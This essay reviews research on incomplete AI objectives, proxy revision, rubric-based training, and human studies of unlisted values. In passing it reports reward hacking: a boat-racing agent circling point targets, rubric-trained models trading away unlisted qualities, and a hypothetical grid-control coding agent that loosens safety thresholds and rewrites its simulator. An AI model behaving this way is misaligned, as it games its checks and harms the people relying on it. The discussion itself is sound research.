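# Values an overseer cannot yet name, and the limits of adding terms to an AI system's objective

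## How revising a proxy is supposed to work, and what it assumes

An AI system that pursues a goal needs the goal in a form it can compute, such as a score to raise or a list of criteria to satisfy. The people who write that objective usually care about more than they put into it. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) recall a case from OpenAI. Engineers there wanted a system to race a boat in a video game, but rewarded it only for the points it scored. The system learned to circle the targets that gave points and did not finish the race.

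The *overseer* is the person or group who sets the objective. An *attribute* is a feature of the world that the overseer values, treated as a quantity that can rise or fall. The *proxy* is the objective that the system receives. It depends on only some of the attributes, and the others are *unmentioned*. Some attributes are left out through haste, but more care would not be enough to include them all. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car, which should drive safely and comfortably, though nobody knows how to write out that aim in full as a quantity to optimise.

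The natural remedy is to let the overseer keep correcting the proxy. The overseer watches the system, notices what the proxy left out, and improves it by adding, dropping or reweighting attributes. This is called *revision*, and it is appealing because nobody has to foresee everything on the first day. But even a single addition takes several steps. The overseer has to recall the value, find a word for it, translate the word into something in the system's model of the world, and then add it to the objective.

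Engineers now routinely revise proxies. They train language models on open-ended tasks with a *rubric*, a checklist of weighted requirements. In the standard version, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) sets out, a judge marks each requirement as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted sum of the marks, divided by the total of the positive weights and clipped to between 0 and 1. This simple proxy fails in an expected way. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a model trained on a medical rubric with the same model before that training. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts, while judges without a rubric preferred the untrained one on 78.4 per cent. The paper's explanation is that a model can satisfy the listed criteria at the expense of unlisted qualities, such as factual precision, relevance and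 conciseness. Both sets of judges were language models, so no doctor has confirmed the loss. Still, the judges were of the same class, and the two comparisons differed mainly in whether the judges had the rubric.

### A model of the missing attribute

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, built the model that later formal papers use and dispute. It describes the state of the world, s, as a list of L numbers, one for each attribute. The overseer's utility U depends on all L attributes and rises with each. Resources are limited, and increasing any attribute uses some of them, so a state is feasible only if g(s) ≤ 0, where the constraint function g rises with every attribute. Each attribute also has a floor, the lowest value it can take. The system receives a proxy that depends on only J of the attributes, where J < L, and maximizes it within the constraint.

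Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its floor in that state. To prove this, suppose some unmentioned attribute were still above its floor. The system could lower it slightly without lowering the proxy, which would free some room under the constraint, and use that room to raise an attribute the proxy does mention. The proxy would then rise, so the state could not have been final. This requires no hostility towards the unmentioned attribute, only that the attribute uses resources and the proxy assigns no value to leaving them there.

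Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that this result is unsurprising and that the final state need not be bad. How bad it is depends on how much the overseer loses when an attribute reaches its floor. Their second theorem therefore concerns the size of the loss, which depends on a condition called compactness. The condition holds if, for any level of utility u, the states that satisfy the constraint and are worth at least u form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worse than u. If and only if this condition holds, optimising any incomplete proxy lowers utility to any given level, provided that the floor of an unmentioned attribute is low enough.

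### Putting into the proxy what matters most at present

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model revision as a game in rounds. At regular intervals, the overseer looks at what has happened so far and sends the system either a proxy, old or new, or a signal to switch off. This alone guarantees nothing, because a system might wreck an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain in a mentioned one. Against the worst such system, the overseer can do no better than to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an *efficient* system, which may take resources away from unmentioned attributes but uses all of them to increase the proxy.

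Which attributes the overseer should mention depends on their *sensitivity*. For attribute i, this is (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂g/∂sᵢ), the utility gained per unit of constraint used up by a small increase in that attribute. Scarce attributes tend to have a high sensitivity and abundant ones a low sensitivity. Three results follow under the standing assumptions that compactness holds, U is concave (returns diminish), g is convex (each further increase uses up more of the constraint), and both functions are smooth.

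- Theorem 3: if the proxy contains the J attributes with strictly the highest sensitivities in the present state, and the system is efficient, then any small enough change that raises the proxy also raises true utility.
- Proposition 4: if the system also moves slowly enough to stay within that safe neighbourhood until the next revision, the overseer can chain such steps together and gain from each, until the J + 1 highest sensitivities are equal.
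- Proposition 5: if the system in addition keeps every unmentioned attribute constant, and the overseer always mentions the most and the least sensitive attributes, the process converges on the best feasible state.

The paper's supplement, *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), gives the clearest version of the reasoning behind Proposition 5, which resembles the economist's rule for spending a budget. As long as two sensitivities differ, a trade between those two attributes raises utility. Improvement remains possible until all the sensitivities are equal and all resources are in use. If U is concave and g is convex, no feasible state is better than that one.

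Recent training methods look like rough versions of the same procedure. *EvoRubrics* (2026) describes OnlineRubrics, a method in which an outside language model compares pairs of answers, extracts criteria that capture the difference in quality, and adds them to a growing pool. *RARE* (2026) instead replaces criteria that have become saturated and keeps the rest. In *MetaRubric* (2026), training revised 45.2 per cent of the criteria for HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by human experts. Restarting training with the final list recovered only 5.0 and 20.7 per cent of the gains in two comparisons. The theory would predict this, because sensitivities change as the state changes, so the right proxy for the end of training may be wrong for the beginning. *MetaRubric* offers a similar explanation, that revision matches the criteria to the errors a model is making at the time.

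### The list the overseer picks from

All three results rest on the unstated assumption that the overseer has a list of attributes, numbered 1 to L, from which to choose. *Avoiding the Midas Touch* says that "the human must decide which attributes to inform the robot about", but nobody can decide this about an attribute that is not on the list. To choose the J most sensitive attributes, or the most and the least sensitive, the overseer must also know how every attribute on the list compares with every other in the current state, including those that have never been in a proxy.

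The practical methods narrow the choice in the same way. *DR Tulu* (2025) instructs the model that writes new criteria to find dimensions of quality that the existing rubric misses. It also restricts the model to "observable, objective, actionable criteria" and allows it to return nothing if the rubric is already comprehensive. This is sensible, since a vague criterion makes a poor reward, but it means that any criterion added to the rubric is one a model could already put into words after reading the answers.

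A worked example shows how much depends on which attributes the proxy lists. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a content recommendation site whose designers care about ad revenue (A), engagement quality (B), content diversity (C) and community well-being (D). Utility is A + B + C + D, and limits on users' attention and screen space keep the sum of the four squares at or below 100. In their run, every pair of attributes the designers might choose as a proxy eventually leads to a loss of utility. The version used here keeps these formulas but lets no attribute fall below zero, because a sum of squares rises with an attribute only when that attribute is positive.

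Suppose the site starts at A = 3, B = 3, C = 5 and D = 7. The squares add up to 92, so the state is feasible with a little room to spare, and utility is 18. The sensitivity of an attribute here is 1 divided by twice its value, which is 1/6 for A and B, 1/10 for C, and 1/14 for D.

An overseer who can name all four attributes can follow Proposition 5. The first proxy pairs A, which ties with B as the most sensitive attribute, with D, the least sensitive. The system leaves B and C unchanged and equalizes A and D at about 5.74 each, which raises utility to 19.5. A second revision, on A and B, raises it to 19.9, and a third, on A and D again, to 19.97. The process approaches the optimum of 20, where each attribute is at 5.

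If the overseer has no word for D, the recipe fails at its first step, because D is half of the first pair. The overseer can still revise over A, B and C, and the best proxy available on those terms is their sum. The system then trades away D for more of the other three until D reaches zero and A, B and C are at about 5.77 each. All three figures that the overseer can ask for have improved, and their total has risen from 11 to 17.3. Since D contributes nothing, utility is also 17.3, which is less than the 18 the site started with.

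| Final state | A | B | C | D | A + B + C | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 11 | 18 |
| Revision over A, B and C only | 5.77 | 5.77 | 5.77 | 0 | 17.3 | 17.3 |
| The same, with D fixed at 7 | 4.12 | 4.12 | 4.12 | 7 | 12.4 | 19.4 |
| Revision over all four | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 20 |

A system that left D at 7 would do much better, at 19.4, but it would have to protect a quantity that nobody had told it about. Stopping the system in time would do better still, at least on a favourable path where A, B and C stay equal and all the resources are in use. On that path, utility rises from 19.4 to 20 as D falls from 7 to 5, then declines to 17.3 as D falls further. An overseer who could sense that things overall had begun to get worse, without knowing why, and who stopped the system at that moment would reach the optimum.

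The loss in this example is modest because the floor is at zero, but it grows with the number of attributes the overseer cannot name. If the overseer can name k of the four, the site ends with a utility of 10√k, which is 14.1 when k is 2 and 10 when k is 1.

D falls to zero because the proxy gives it no weight. Some models relax this assumption. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) considers an agent that gives some weight, though less than it should, to the dimensions its evaluators do not cover, and finds that the agent puts too little effort into them but does not necessarily abandon them. How much this helps depends on how much weight remains. If the recommender gave D a tenth of its proper weight, D would end at about 0.58 and utility at 17.9, still lower than at the start.

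The same arithmetic applies if the overseer finds the word for D but misjudges how much it matters. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that rise with every attribute the overseer values and are wrong only in how they trade one against another. On the frontier of feasible states, no attribute can rise unless another falls. There is a proxy of this kind whose optimisation takes true value down to η or below if and only if some state on that frontier is worth η or less to the overseer. The paper's example is a restaurant agent that has learned to care about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but gives up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals. In the recommender, the frontier includes the state with A at 10 and everything else at zero, which is worth only 10. The paper proves that such proxies exist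 but does not estimate how often training would produce one. Even so, revision evidently has to get the weights roughly right as well as name the attributes.

### Neth's objection

Sven Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) that overseers use a proxy because they lack certain measurements, and that this kind of revision requires those same measurements. Different states call for different attributes in the proxy, so the overseer must in principle be able to measure every attribute. Sensitivity is a rate of change of true utility, so the overseer must be able to measure true utility too. Proposition 5 also requires the system to hold constant a set of attributes that perhaps nobody can measure.

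Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell attribute the limit on J to engineering and cognitive constraints that make it intractable to give the system the complete set of attributes. Their theorems would be useful to an overseer who knew all L attributes well but could build only a few of them into the system at a time. This overseer would not have to know U everywhere, since the sensitivities in the present state are enough to choose the attributes. (However, the proxy in the theorems is true utility with the unmentioned attributes frozen at their present values, so it already includes a good part of U.) The objection therefore counts against revision as a remedy for not knowing the full list of attributes, which is the harder case and the one that "incomplete" usually brings to mind. It does not refute revision as a way to work around limits on how much the overseer can build into the system at once.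 Neth accepts that changing the proxy over time can sometimes avert failure, but denies that it solves the problem.

Neth also finds the compactness condition both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the theorem guarantees harm only if some floor is low enough, which it may not be. For example, compactness holds for two attributes x and y, neither below zero, with utility x + y and the constraint 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. A system that maximises x alone ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero. That is a large loss for someone who started at (3, 3) with utility 6, but a small gain for someone who started at (2, 2) with utility 4. The condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function that has a lower limit, although a proxy can plainly fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

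Neth replaces it with two conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every feasible state where true utility is at its maximum, at least one unmentioned attribute is above its floor. The first theorem shows that, under this condition, maximising the proxy never reaches the best state. *Actual Balance*, which is stronger, holds if some unmentioned attribute starts above its floor and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the starting state. Under this condition, maximising the proxy eventually leaves the overseer worse off than doing nothing.

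The recommender meets both conditions. The optimum has D at 5, and no feasible state with D at zero is worth more than 17.3, which is below the starting utility of 18. Had the site started at (3, 3, 4, 6), with a utility of 16, only Minimal Balance would hold, and the same incomplete proxy would have left it better off. These results concern the long run and do not show how soon problems would arise. They are still useful for values an overseer cannot yet name, because the overseer can believe that Actual Balance holds without identifying the attribute at stake. It is enough to think that the world now contains something outside the proxy whose loss no gain inside the proxy could make up for.

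### Why an attribute goes unmentioned

In the formal model, an unmentioned attribute is a number that the proxy leaves out. The model does not record why it was left out, but the reason determines whether the next revision can add it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw their reasons from the economics of contracts, where economists have long known that two parties can hardly ever write everything down. The parties may fail to think of a circumstance, or may judge it too costly to spell out. They may be unable to describe or observe it well enough for a court to enforce the clause. Or they may leave it open on purpose and expect to renegotiate when they know more. Each of these reasons has a parallel in reward design, and the parallel to renegotiation is revision. But the categories are too broad to show what revision can reach. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield group what designers did not think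 of with what they perhaps could not have thought of, and the two are better kept apart. The recommender whose proxy omits community well-being can again serve as an example.

The designers may have left an attribute out to save effort. They know it matters, but it is very hard to measure, so they do without it for now. Similarly, a contract for a hundred pounds of peas might not mention rotten peas, although either party could add the clause in a moment. The theorems fit this kind of omission, and revision handles it well, one attribute at a time.

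It is less clear whether revision can keep up when there are very many such items. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, describe a coding agent that runs the software of a power grid and earns reward for few outages and for passing simulation tests. The agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, and it rewrites the simulator. The designer can forbid either trick after spotting it, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance. Marklund and colleagues prove that, when the objective is fixed beforehand, a very capable agent is safe only if the designer supplies a prohibitive amount of information. The basic proof makes the severe assumption that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another, and an extension relaxes this only for outcomes within the same known group. The paper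 leaves open whether continually updating the objective would avert the catastrophe.

The designers may also have forgotten the community when they wrote the objective, though they would all have agreed at once to include it if a colleague had brought it up. Revision can fix this too, but only if something reminds them before the damage is irreversible.

The situation is different if the overseer senses that the site has gotten worse but cannot say how. Well-being is then an *unnamed* attribute, one that matters to the overseer but that they cannot yet put into words. The formal game lets them send either a new proxy or a signal to switch off. Only the off signal is useful here, because they cannot tell the system what to do differently.

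An overseer may also be able to name a value that the system cannot represent. Every system models the world with some set of objects and variables, its *ontology*, and the recommender's might contain clicks, viewing times and topics but nothing that corresponds to a community. The overseer has recalled and named the value, but revision fails at the next step, translating it into the system's ontology. The nearest equivalent in Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield is a reward that nobody can implement because it depends on a learning problem that no known technique solves. If the designers add a term for community anyway, the system may tie it to the closest variable it has, such as the number of friendly comments, and they will have added a different attribute from the one they meant.

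Finally, the designers may not perceive the attribute at all. Well-being might decline too slowly for anyone to notice, or decline among users whom the designers never hear from. Nothing then prompts the designers to search for a word for it or to switch the system off. They see revenue, engagement and diversity going up, and at the next revision they send the same proxy again.

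## How many of their own objectives people leave out

The mildest omission is an attribute that the overseer has forgotten but would include if reminded. Researchers can measure this fairly easily by asking people what matters to them in a decision, showing them a longer list, and counting what they add.

In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked business students to write down every objective that seemed relevant to a decision. In decision research, an *objective* is one thing a person wants from a decision, such as a low cost or a good location, so it corresponds to an attribute and not to the whole goal of an AI system. The researchers then showed each participant a master list of about thirty objectives. Participants ticked the ones they considered relevant and matched them to the items they had already written. A ticked objective with no match counted as *recognised*,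 meaning that the participant considered it relevant but had not written it down.

In the first study, 62 MBA students recalled choosing a business school. Ten per cent had not listed the objective they later ranked first, and 71 per cent had missed at least one of their top five. Participants might have inflated the rank of objectives they remembered thinking of, so the second study, with 70 executive MBA students, put a week between the listing and the ranking. This time 35 per cent had missed their most important objective. The third study ruled out haste as an explanation by giving its 28 participants, who were then choosing a summer internship, a week to think, a reminder halfway through and encouragement to consult other people.

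| Decision | Participants | Relevant objectives | Written unprompted | Only recognised | Share omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business school, already chosen | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 56% |
| Executive MBA, already chosen | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 | 54% |
| Internship, still open | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 | 53% |

According to the paper's abstract, people left out "nearly half" of their objectives, but in each study they left out slightly more than half. The internship students rated the objectives they had only recognised as almost as important as the ones they had written, with averages of 6.8 and 7.4 on a nine-point scale. Revision in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model depends on choosing the attributes that matter most at the moment, but a first list may leave out even the most important one.

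The exact share is less reliable than the general finding. Some participants matched objectives too loosely, which hides omissions. One paired a wish for multicultural coworkers with "provides opportunities to interact with senior managers". The master lists also split objectives into narrow entries, which inflates the number of omissions. The internship list has separate entries for enhancing a résumé, becoming more attractive to employers and working at a respected company. A student who wrote down only one of these and matched it once would count as having forgotten the other two.

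Bond and colleagues also report a case from business. In the 1990s, the disc-drive maker Seagate Technology bought about a dozen software firms and had to turn them into one company. Keeney interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, asking in turn about customers, shareholders, employees and society, and then sent each executive a written list to correct. The combined list had 39 specific objectives. The average executive had named 14 of them, or 36 per cent, and only one had named more than half. However, the executives approved the combined list as a group and did not tick it item by item. The 36 per cent is therefore the average share of the company's objectives that one executive named, and some executives may not have cared about everything they left out.

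### Which prompts help

Bond, Carlson and Keeney looked for the reasons people leave out objectives in a follow-up, *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (2010). They had 94 students list their objectives for buying a poster, showed them a master list, and asked why they had missed so many. Of the 78 who gave a usable answer, 49 per cent described thinking too narrowly, so that whole areas never came to mind, and 36 per cent described thinking too little. Another 6 per cent said they could not put their objectives into words.

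The paper's other evidence for narrow thinking is weaker than it looks. Bond and colleagues sorted the objectives from the 2008 studies into four groups by topic, ranked the groups for each participant by how many objectives the participant had written, and compared the counts with a model in which topic makes no difference. In the first study, participants averaged 2.60 objectives in their fullest group and 0.58 in their emptiest, while the model predicted 1.84 and 1.36. But ranking the groups by their counts produces a gap like this even when topic has no effect. If someone has 14 relevant objectives in groups of 3, 3, 4 and 4, and writes down six at random, the fullest group will contain about 2.5 of the six on average and the emptiest about 0.6, which is close to the observed counts.

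The experiments on remedies are more informative. Twenty doctoral students listed their objectives for a dissertation topic, then got a second chance with headings such as "personal objectives after graduating". They added 4.5 objectives to an initial 7.25. Either the headings or the second chance could have caused the increase, so the next experiment gave 158 MBA students a single attempt in one of three formats: a blank page, headings, or four sample objectives. Students with headings wrote more lines than those with a blank page, 12.7 against 9.2, but both groups later recognised 7.9 objectives they had missed, so the headings had made the lists more specific but no more complete. Students who saw sample objectives did worse, later recognising 10.8 they had missed. Memory researchers call this effect part-list cueing, in which seeing some items from a set can make the others harder to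 recall.

In the last experiment, 295 students made a first list of internship objectives, averaging 6.4 items, and the experiment then varied what they read. The warning in the table was that people typically list less than half of their significant objectives at the first attempt.

| Request | Objectives added, on average | Participants who added any |
|---|---|---|
| Review your list and add any you missed | 0.55 | 20.0% |
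| Warning, then add any | 2.77 | 87.7% |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 | 86.5% |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 | 94.0% |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 | 86.7% |
| Warning, then add any, under four headings | 3.56 | 81.4% |

Asking people whether they have missed anything is nearly useless, because most of them think they have not. They find more once a warning convinces them that something is missing, and still more when they are also given a demanding target. Adding headings to the warning helps little, and the difference between those two rows could easily be chance. This suggests that an overseer making a routine revision should start by assuming the list is about half complete.

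Participants rated the added objectives about as highly as the original ones, at 7.23 and 7.28. The similar ratings are weaker support than they seem, because the warning had told participants that the objectives people miss are "just as important to them". A target of nine also pressures people to fill the lines, so the number of added items doesn't show how many they remembered and how many they made up to comply.

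### Remembered or constructed

A large literature in psychology gives reason to take that last possibility seriously. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) summarises Paul Slovic's 1995 argument that people do not have complete preference orderings, but build preferences when asked, from whatever considerations seem relevant at the time. One sign of this is that people may choose A over B yet give B the higher score when they rate the two separately. On this reading, a student who ticks "provides flexibility for personal interests during the summer" may have got the wish from the list rather than remembered it. Bond and colleagues (2010) allow for this when they describe generating objectives as either recalling them or constructing them from more general knowledge.

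Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell treat the overseer's utility as fixed, so a better list brings the proxy closer to it. If making the list helps create the values on it, the utility changes with the questions asked, and whoever writes the questions has some control over how it changes. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises this objection to AI systems that learn what people want by interacting with them, because such systems help produce the preferences they are supposed to satisfy.

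Bond and colleagues included one check in the internship study. When participants rated their objectives, the list contained an item that nobody had proposed, "allows me to mentor other employees", which scored only 2.9. An item about communication skills, which few had ticked, scored 4.7. So the participants did not approve of everything put in front of them. But they had ticked the recognised objectives themselves and had mostly not ticked these two, so the recognised objectives would score higher whether participants already held them or formed them on reading the master list.

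In the experiments reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants moved towards considerations that an AI raised in conversation. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) found that up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini temporarily shifted people's reported value priorities towards personal concerns. Neither result settles whether the objectives people list come from outside, because a reminder of something they already cared about would also move them towards it.

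Other evidence could separate the two readings. If students who recognise "near family or friends" had applied mostly to firms close to home before seeing a list, then the objective already influenced their choices and the list only reminded them of it. A second unprompted list some weeks later would also help, because a passing suggestion should fade faster than a lasting concern. The sharpest test would show "puts me in a small team" to a random half of the participants and the incompatible "puts me in a large team" to the other half. If 70 per cent of each half ticked the item they saw, at least 40 per cent of people would presumably have ticked whichever item they were shown, and their ticks would be evidence of suggestion. Bond and colleagues ran no test of this kind, so their figure of just over half is an upper limit on how much of what was on the lists the participants had forgotten.

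Some evidence suggests that people have stable concerns to recall. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers to rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The overall scores agreed only moderately (reliability of 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the weight the researchers gave to originality, feasibility, clarity and other criteria stayed stable. Because the experimenters supplied those criteria, the result cannot show whether the researchers would have come up with them.

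### Criteria that appear during grading

People who evaluate the output of language models run into the same difficulty. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners build automatic checks for a model doing the simple task of picking out well-known people and organisations from tweets. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out those criteria by grading. Shankar and colleagues named this *criteria drift*.

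The practitioners changed their criteria in two ways, and five of the nine did both. Some added a criterion when they met a new kind of bad output, and some reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two began by failing any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs decided that it was enough if most of the items were proper nouns. Another had to decide whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet contained only the hashtag, and remarked that "it's hard to know until you see it". Adding terms to a proxy deals with the first kind of change but not the second, where an existing term keeps its name but changes its meaning.

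Researchers later found the effect in other tasks. Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Keeping Score?*, observed 12 practitioners who used a language model to score patient records, essays, products or résumés. They too discovered criteria gradually as they looked at the scores, and one wondered, "are these criteria ever going to be exhaustive?" In *iRULER* (2026), people who applied their own rubrics to writing samples found logical flaws in the rubrics and made the descriptions of each level more precise. The methods that add criteria to a scoring list during a model's training build on the same observation.

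Drift does not always continue, and it does not always improve the list. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), experts made no major structural changes to their criteria after using the chatbot they were judging, though they had already clarified those criteria in an earlier round. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found that some themes became less common when people wrote criteria with the outputs in front of them. It suggests that concrete examples may narrow attention to what they contain, and leaves open how much of the drift is genuine and how much is a response to those particular outputs. Slovic's problem with a master list therefore arises with outputs too.

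Standards can also rise while the list of criteria stays the same. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes from a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. From May 2023 to August 2024, the share of votes that rejected both answers rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pairs of unchanged models. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner did not change. Voters gave no reasons for rejecting both answers, so they may have started to care about something new, noticed more faults of a familiar kind, or wanted more of the same qualities. An overseer who records only approval and disapproval would see dissatisfaction grow without learning what to add to the objective.

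### Asking a language model for the list

Having an AI system write the master list would save work, but the list may be incomplete. Simon and Siebert, in *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, compared such lists with six published sets of objectives that decision analysts had worked out for organisations and public policy. They scored each list from 1 to 7 on nine properties. The median score was 6.25 for being understandable but 2.75 for completeness. For the evacuation of large buildings, the lists omitted risks to responders and the effect on friends and relatives. For automated driving, they omitted speed and comfort. The most complete lists were for energy decisions in a defence department, perhaps because the analysts had taken their objectives from public documents that the model could have learned from.

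The scored lists came from GPT-4o Mini, a small model that current systems have far surpassed, so the scores don't show what a model would produce now. Despite the low scores, Keeney, who had written the benchmark for evacuations, judged both of the model's lists for that case to be "better than most individuals could create".

Simon and Siebert advise people to write their own list before looking at the model's, so that it does not anchor them. The 2010 experiments support this order. Students missed more objectives when they saw four examples at the start, but when they saw a full master list afterwards, they accepted many objectives they had left out. Writing first also leaves a record of what people wanted before the model made any suggestions. Chopra and colleagues reversed this order with a tool that derives scoring criteria from the data and lets people edit them. The experts who tried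 it quickly came to trust those criteria, which is convenient but makes it hard to know whether the criteria reflect the experts' views or the tool's suggestions.

### Estimating what is still missing

After several people have listed their objectives, the Good–Turing rule, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, can be used to estimate the chance that the next objective mentioned will be new. The estimate is n₁/N, where N is the total number of mentions and n₁ is the number of objectives mentioned exactly once. If a group has made 60 mentions, and 12 objectives came up only once, the estimate is 12/60, or 0.2.

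If any one of the 60 mentions had come last, it would have been new only if none of the other 59 matched it, which is true of exactly 12. If the order of the mentions carries no information, the next mention should therefore have about a 12 in 60 chance of being new.

Bond and colleagues' table of the Seagate interviews records 170 mentions of 39 objectives by twelve executives. Three of the objectives were each named by only one executive, so the rule gives 3/170, or about 0.018. Since no executive counts twice for the same objective, the mentions are not independent draws, and it is more natural to estimate how many new objectives a thirteenth executive would add. The same reasoning gives 3/12, or a quarter of an objective. Each executive had named about a third of the list, but together they had come close to naming everything that people like them would name.

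This is a good argument for asking many people, but the estimate has limits even for objectives that people can name. It assumes that the thirteenth person resembles the first twelve, and a customer or a junior employee might not. It depends on how finely the analyst divides the objectives, because merging similar ones removes single mentions. It also measures how often people would mention the missing objectives, not how much those objectives matter. One of Seagate's three single mentions was "be a good corporate citizen", the only objective anyone named on behalf of society, so that category would have been empty if one executive had been away.

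The rule gives no information about values that nobody can name. Let pᵢ be the chance that a given mention is of objective i. The rule estimates the sum of pᵢ over the objectives that have not yet come up. If nobody in the group can put a value into words, its pᵢ is zero, so it adds nothing to that sum and never appears in N or n₁. The data would look the same whether there were one such value or a hundred. Asking more people helps only if one of them can name such a value.

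The master lists also miss objectives that people cannot name, because the researchers compiled them from objectives that they and their students could state. Suppose neither the recommender's designers nor its users have a word for community well-being. If sixty mentions were divided evenly among revenue, engagement and diversity, no objective would be mentioned only once, so the estimated chance of hearing a new one would be zero. That estimate would be correct, since nobody could name well-being, but well-being would still fall to its minimum.

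## Values that get a name only after they are lost

People sometimes find a word for a value that nobody could name before, but often only after they have begun to lose it. In the recommender example, suppose community well-being has always stood at 7. Any two states the designers have seen then differ only in revenue, engagement and diversity, so those three attributes account for every change the designers have felt. Their experience would be the same whether well-being mattered enormously or not at all. The first fall in well-being is therefore the first evidence that it matters, and the first time anyone would need to talk about it.

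Loss alone does not determine whether people find a word for what they lost. In two well-documented cases they did, but in another, people lost something over half a century and hardly remarked on it.

### A name for what happened at work

In *Powerlessness and Social Interpretation*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker (2006) argues that unequal power affects the concepts a society has for understanding itself. Groups with little power have little part in making those concepts, so their members may lack the concepts to explain an important experience to others, or even to understand it themselves. Fricker calls this *hermeneutical injustice*, and her best-known example is Carmita Wood.

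Wood began work in a nuclear physics laboratory at Cornell University in 1966. After a promotion five years later, she regularly dealt with a professor who, as Clanchy (2023) recounts in *Transparency Politics and Its Limits*, would brush against her breasts while reaching for papers. By 1974 she had chronic arm pain that several doctors could not relieve. She asked for a transfer, did not get one, and quit. When an official at the unemployment office asked why, she could not find words for what had happened and said only that her reasons were personal, and the office refused her claim.

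In 1975 Wood asked for help from Lin Farley, who taught a course on women and work at Cornell. Farley's students had been describing unwanted advances in their summer jobs. *How Did Diverse Activists in the Second Wave of the Women's Movement* (Baker, 2005) reports that when Wood told her story, the women realised that each of them had been through something similar and had never told anyone. Farley and two colleagues, Susan Meyer and Karen Sauvigné, planned a public meeting and needed a name for its subject. The journalist Erin Blakemore reports that they considered "coercion" and "intimidation" before settling on "sexual harassment". Their press release of 3 April, *Working Women Join to Fight Sexual Exploitation* (1975), still has "exploitation" in its headline and uses the new phrase only once.

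The meeting in May drew 275 women, and about twenty testified. In the transcript, Working Women United's *Speak-Out on Sexual Harassment of Women at Work* (1975), Connie Korbel of Cornell's personnel department says she cannot remember a job without harassment, but had not realised this until she heard Farley speak. Kate Harps, a secretary, had long blamed the trouble with her boss on her own inability to cope, but was beginning to think the fault lay in "the way it's set up".

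Scholars dispute how much the women could say before they had the phrase. Clanchy, following several earlier critics of Fricker, points out that Wood must have understood a good deal to seek out Farley in particular. Wood's statement in the press release supports this. She lists pinching, rubbing and leering, and says such conditions are as intolerable as poor lighting or insufficient ventilation. According to the release, it was the unemployment service that ruled her reasons "personal" and "non-compelling". If so, Wood's problem was less a lack of words than the lack of a category the official would accept.

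Other women had gone to court before the phrase existed. Baker describes six leading federal cases decided between August 1974 and 1976. Three of the six plaintiffs were Black women, and what they knew about race discrimination helped them see sexual demands at work as discrimination too. Five of the six courts ruled against the women.

The phrase gave people a way to group the cases together. "We all needed to be talking about the same thing," Farley said later. At the speak-out she told the audience that nobody had ever collected data on the problem, and a survey that Meyer and Sauvigné commissioned found that more than 75 per cent of respondents had experienced it. Appeal courts began ruling for the women in 1977, a federal agency adopted guidelines against harassment in 1981, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 1986 that it was illegal discrimination. These changes were not all due to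 the phrase, since the lawsuits were already under way.

Not everyone took the term "sexual harassment" seriously. On the day activists handed out leaflets at a local factory, the men there laughed and shouted "That's sexual harassment!" whenever anybody did anything. Older ideas may keep people from applying even a familiar word where it fits. Falbo (2022), in *Hermeneutical Injustice*, gives the example of "rapist". People picture a rapist as a stranger or a monster, so they hesitate to apply the word to a popular and privileged young athlete.

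### Homesick without leaving home

In the Upper Hunter, a farming region of New South Wales, Australia, open-cut coal mines covered more than 500 square kilometres by the late 1990s, according to The Conversation's *The age of solastalgia*. Distressed residents used to telephone Glenn Albrecht, an environmental philosopher at the nearby University of Newcastle. In *Solastalgia*, Albrecht (2005) describes sitting at the dining table with his wife, Jill, looking for a word for this distress. "Nostalgia" came close, because doctors once used it for an illness brought on by homesickness, but the residents had not left home. The Albrechts combined "solace" and "desolation" with the ending *-algia*, meaning pain. *Solastalgia* is the distress people feel when the home they love changes while they are still living there.

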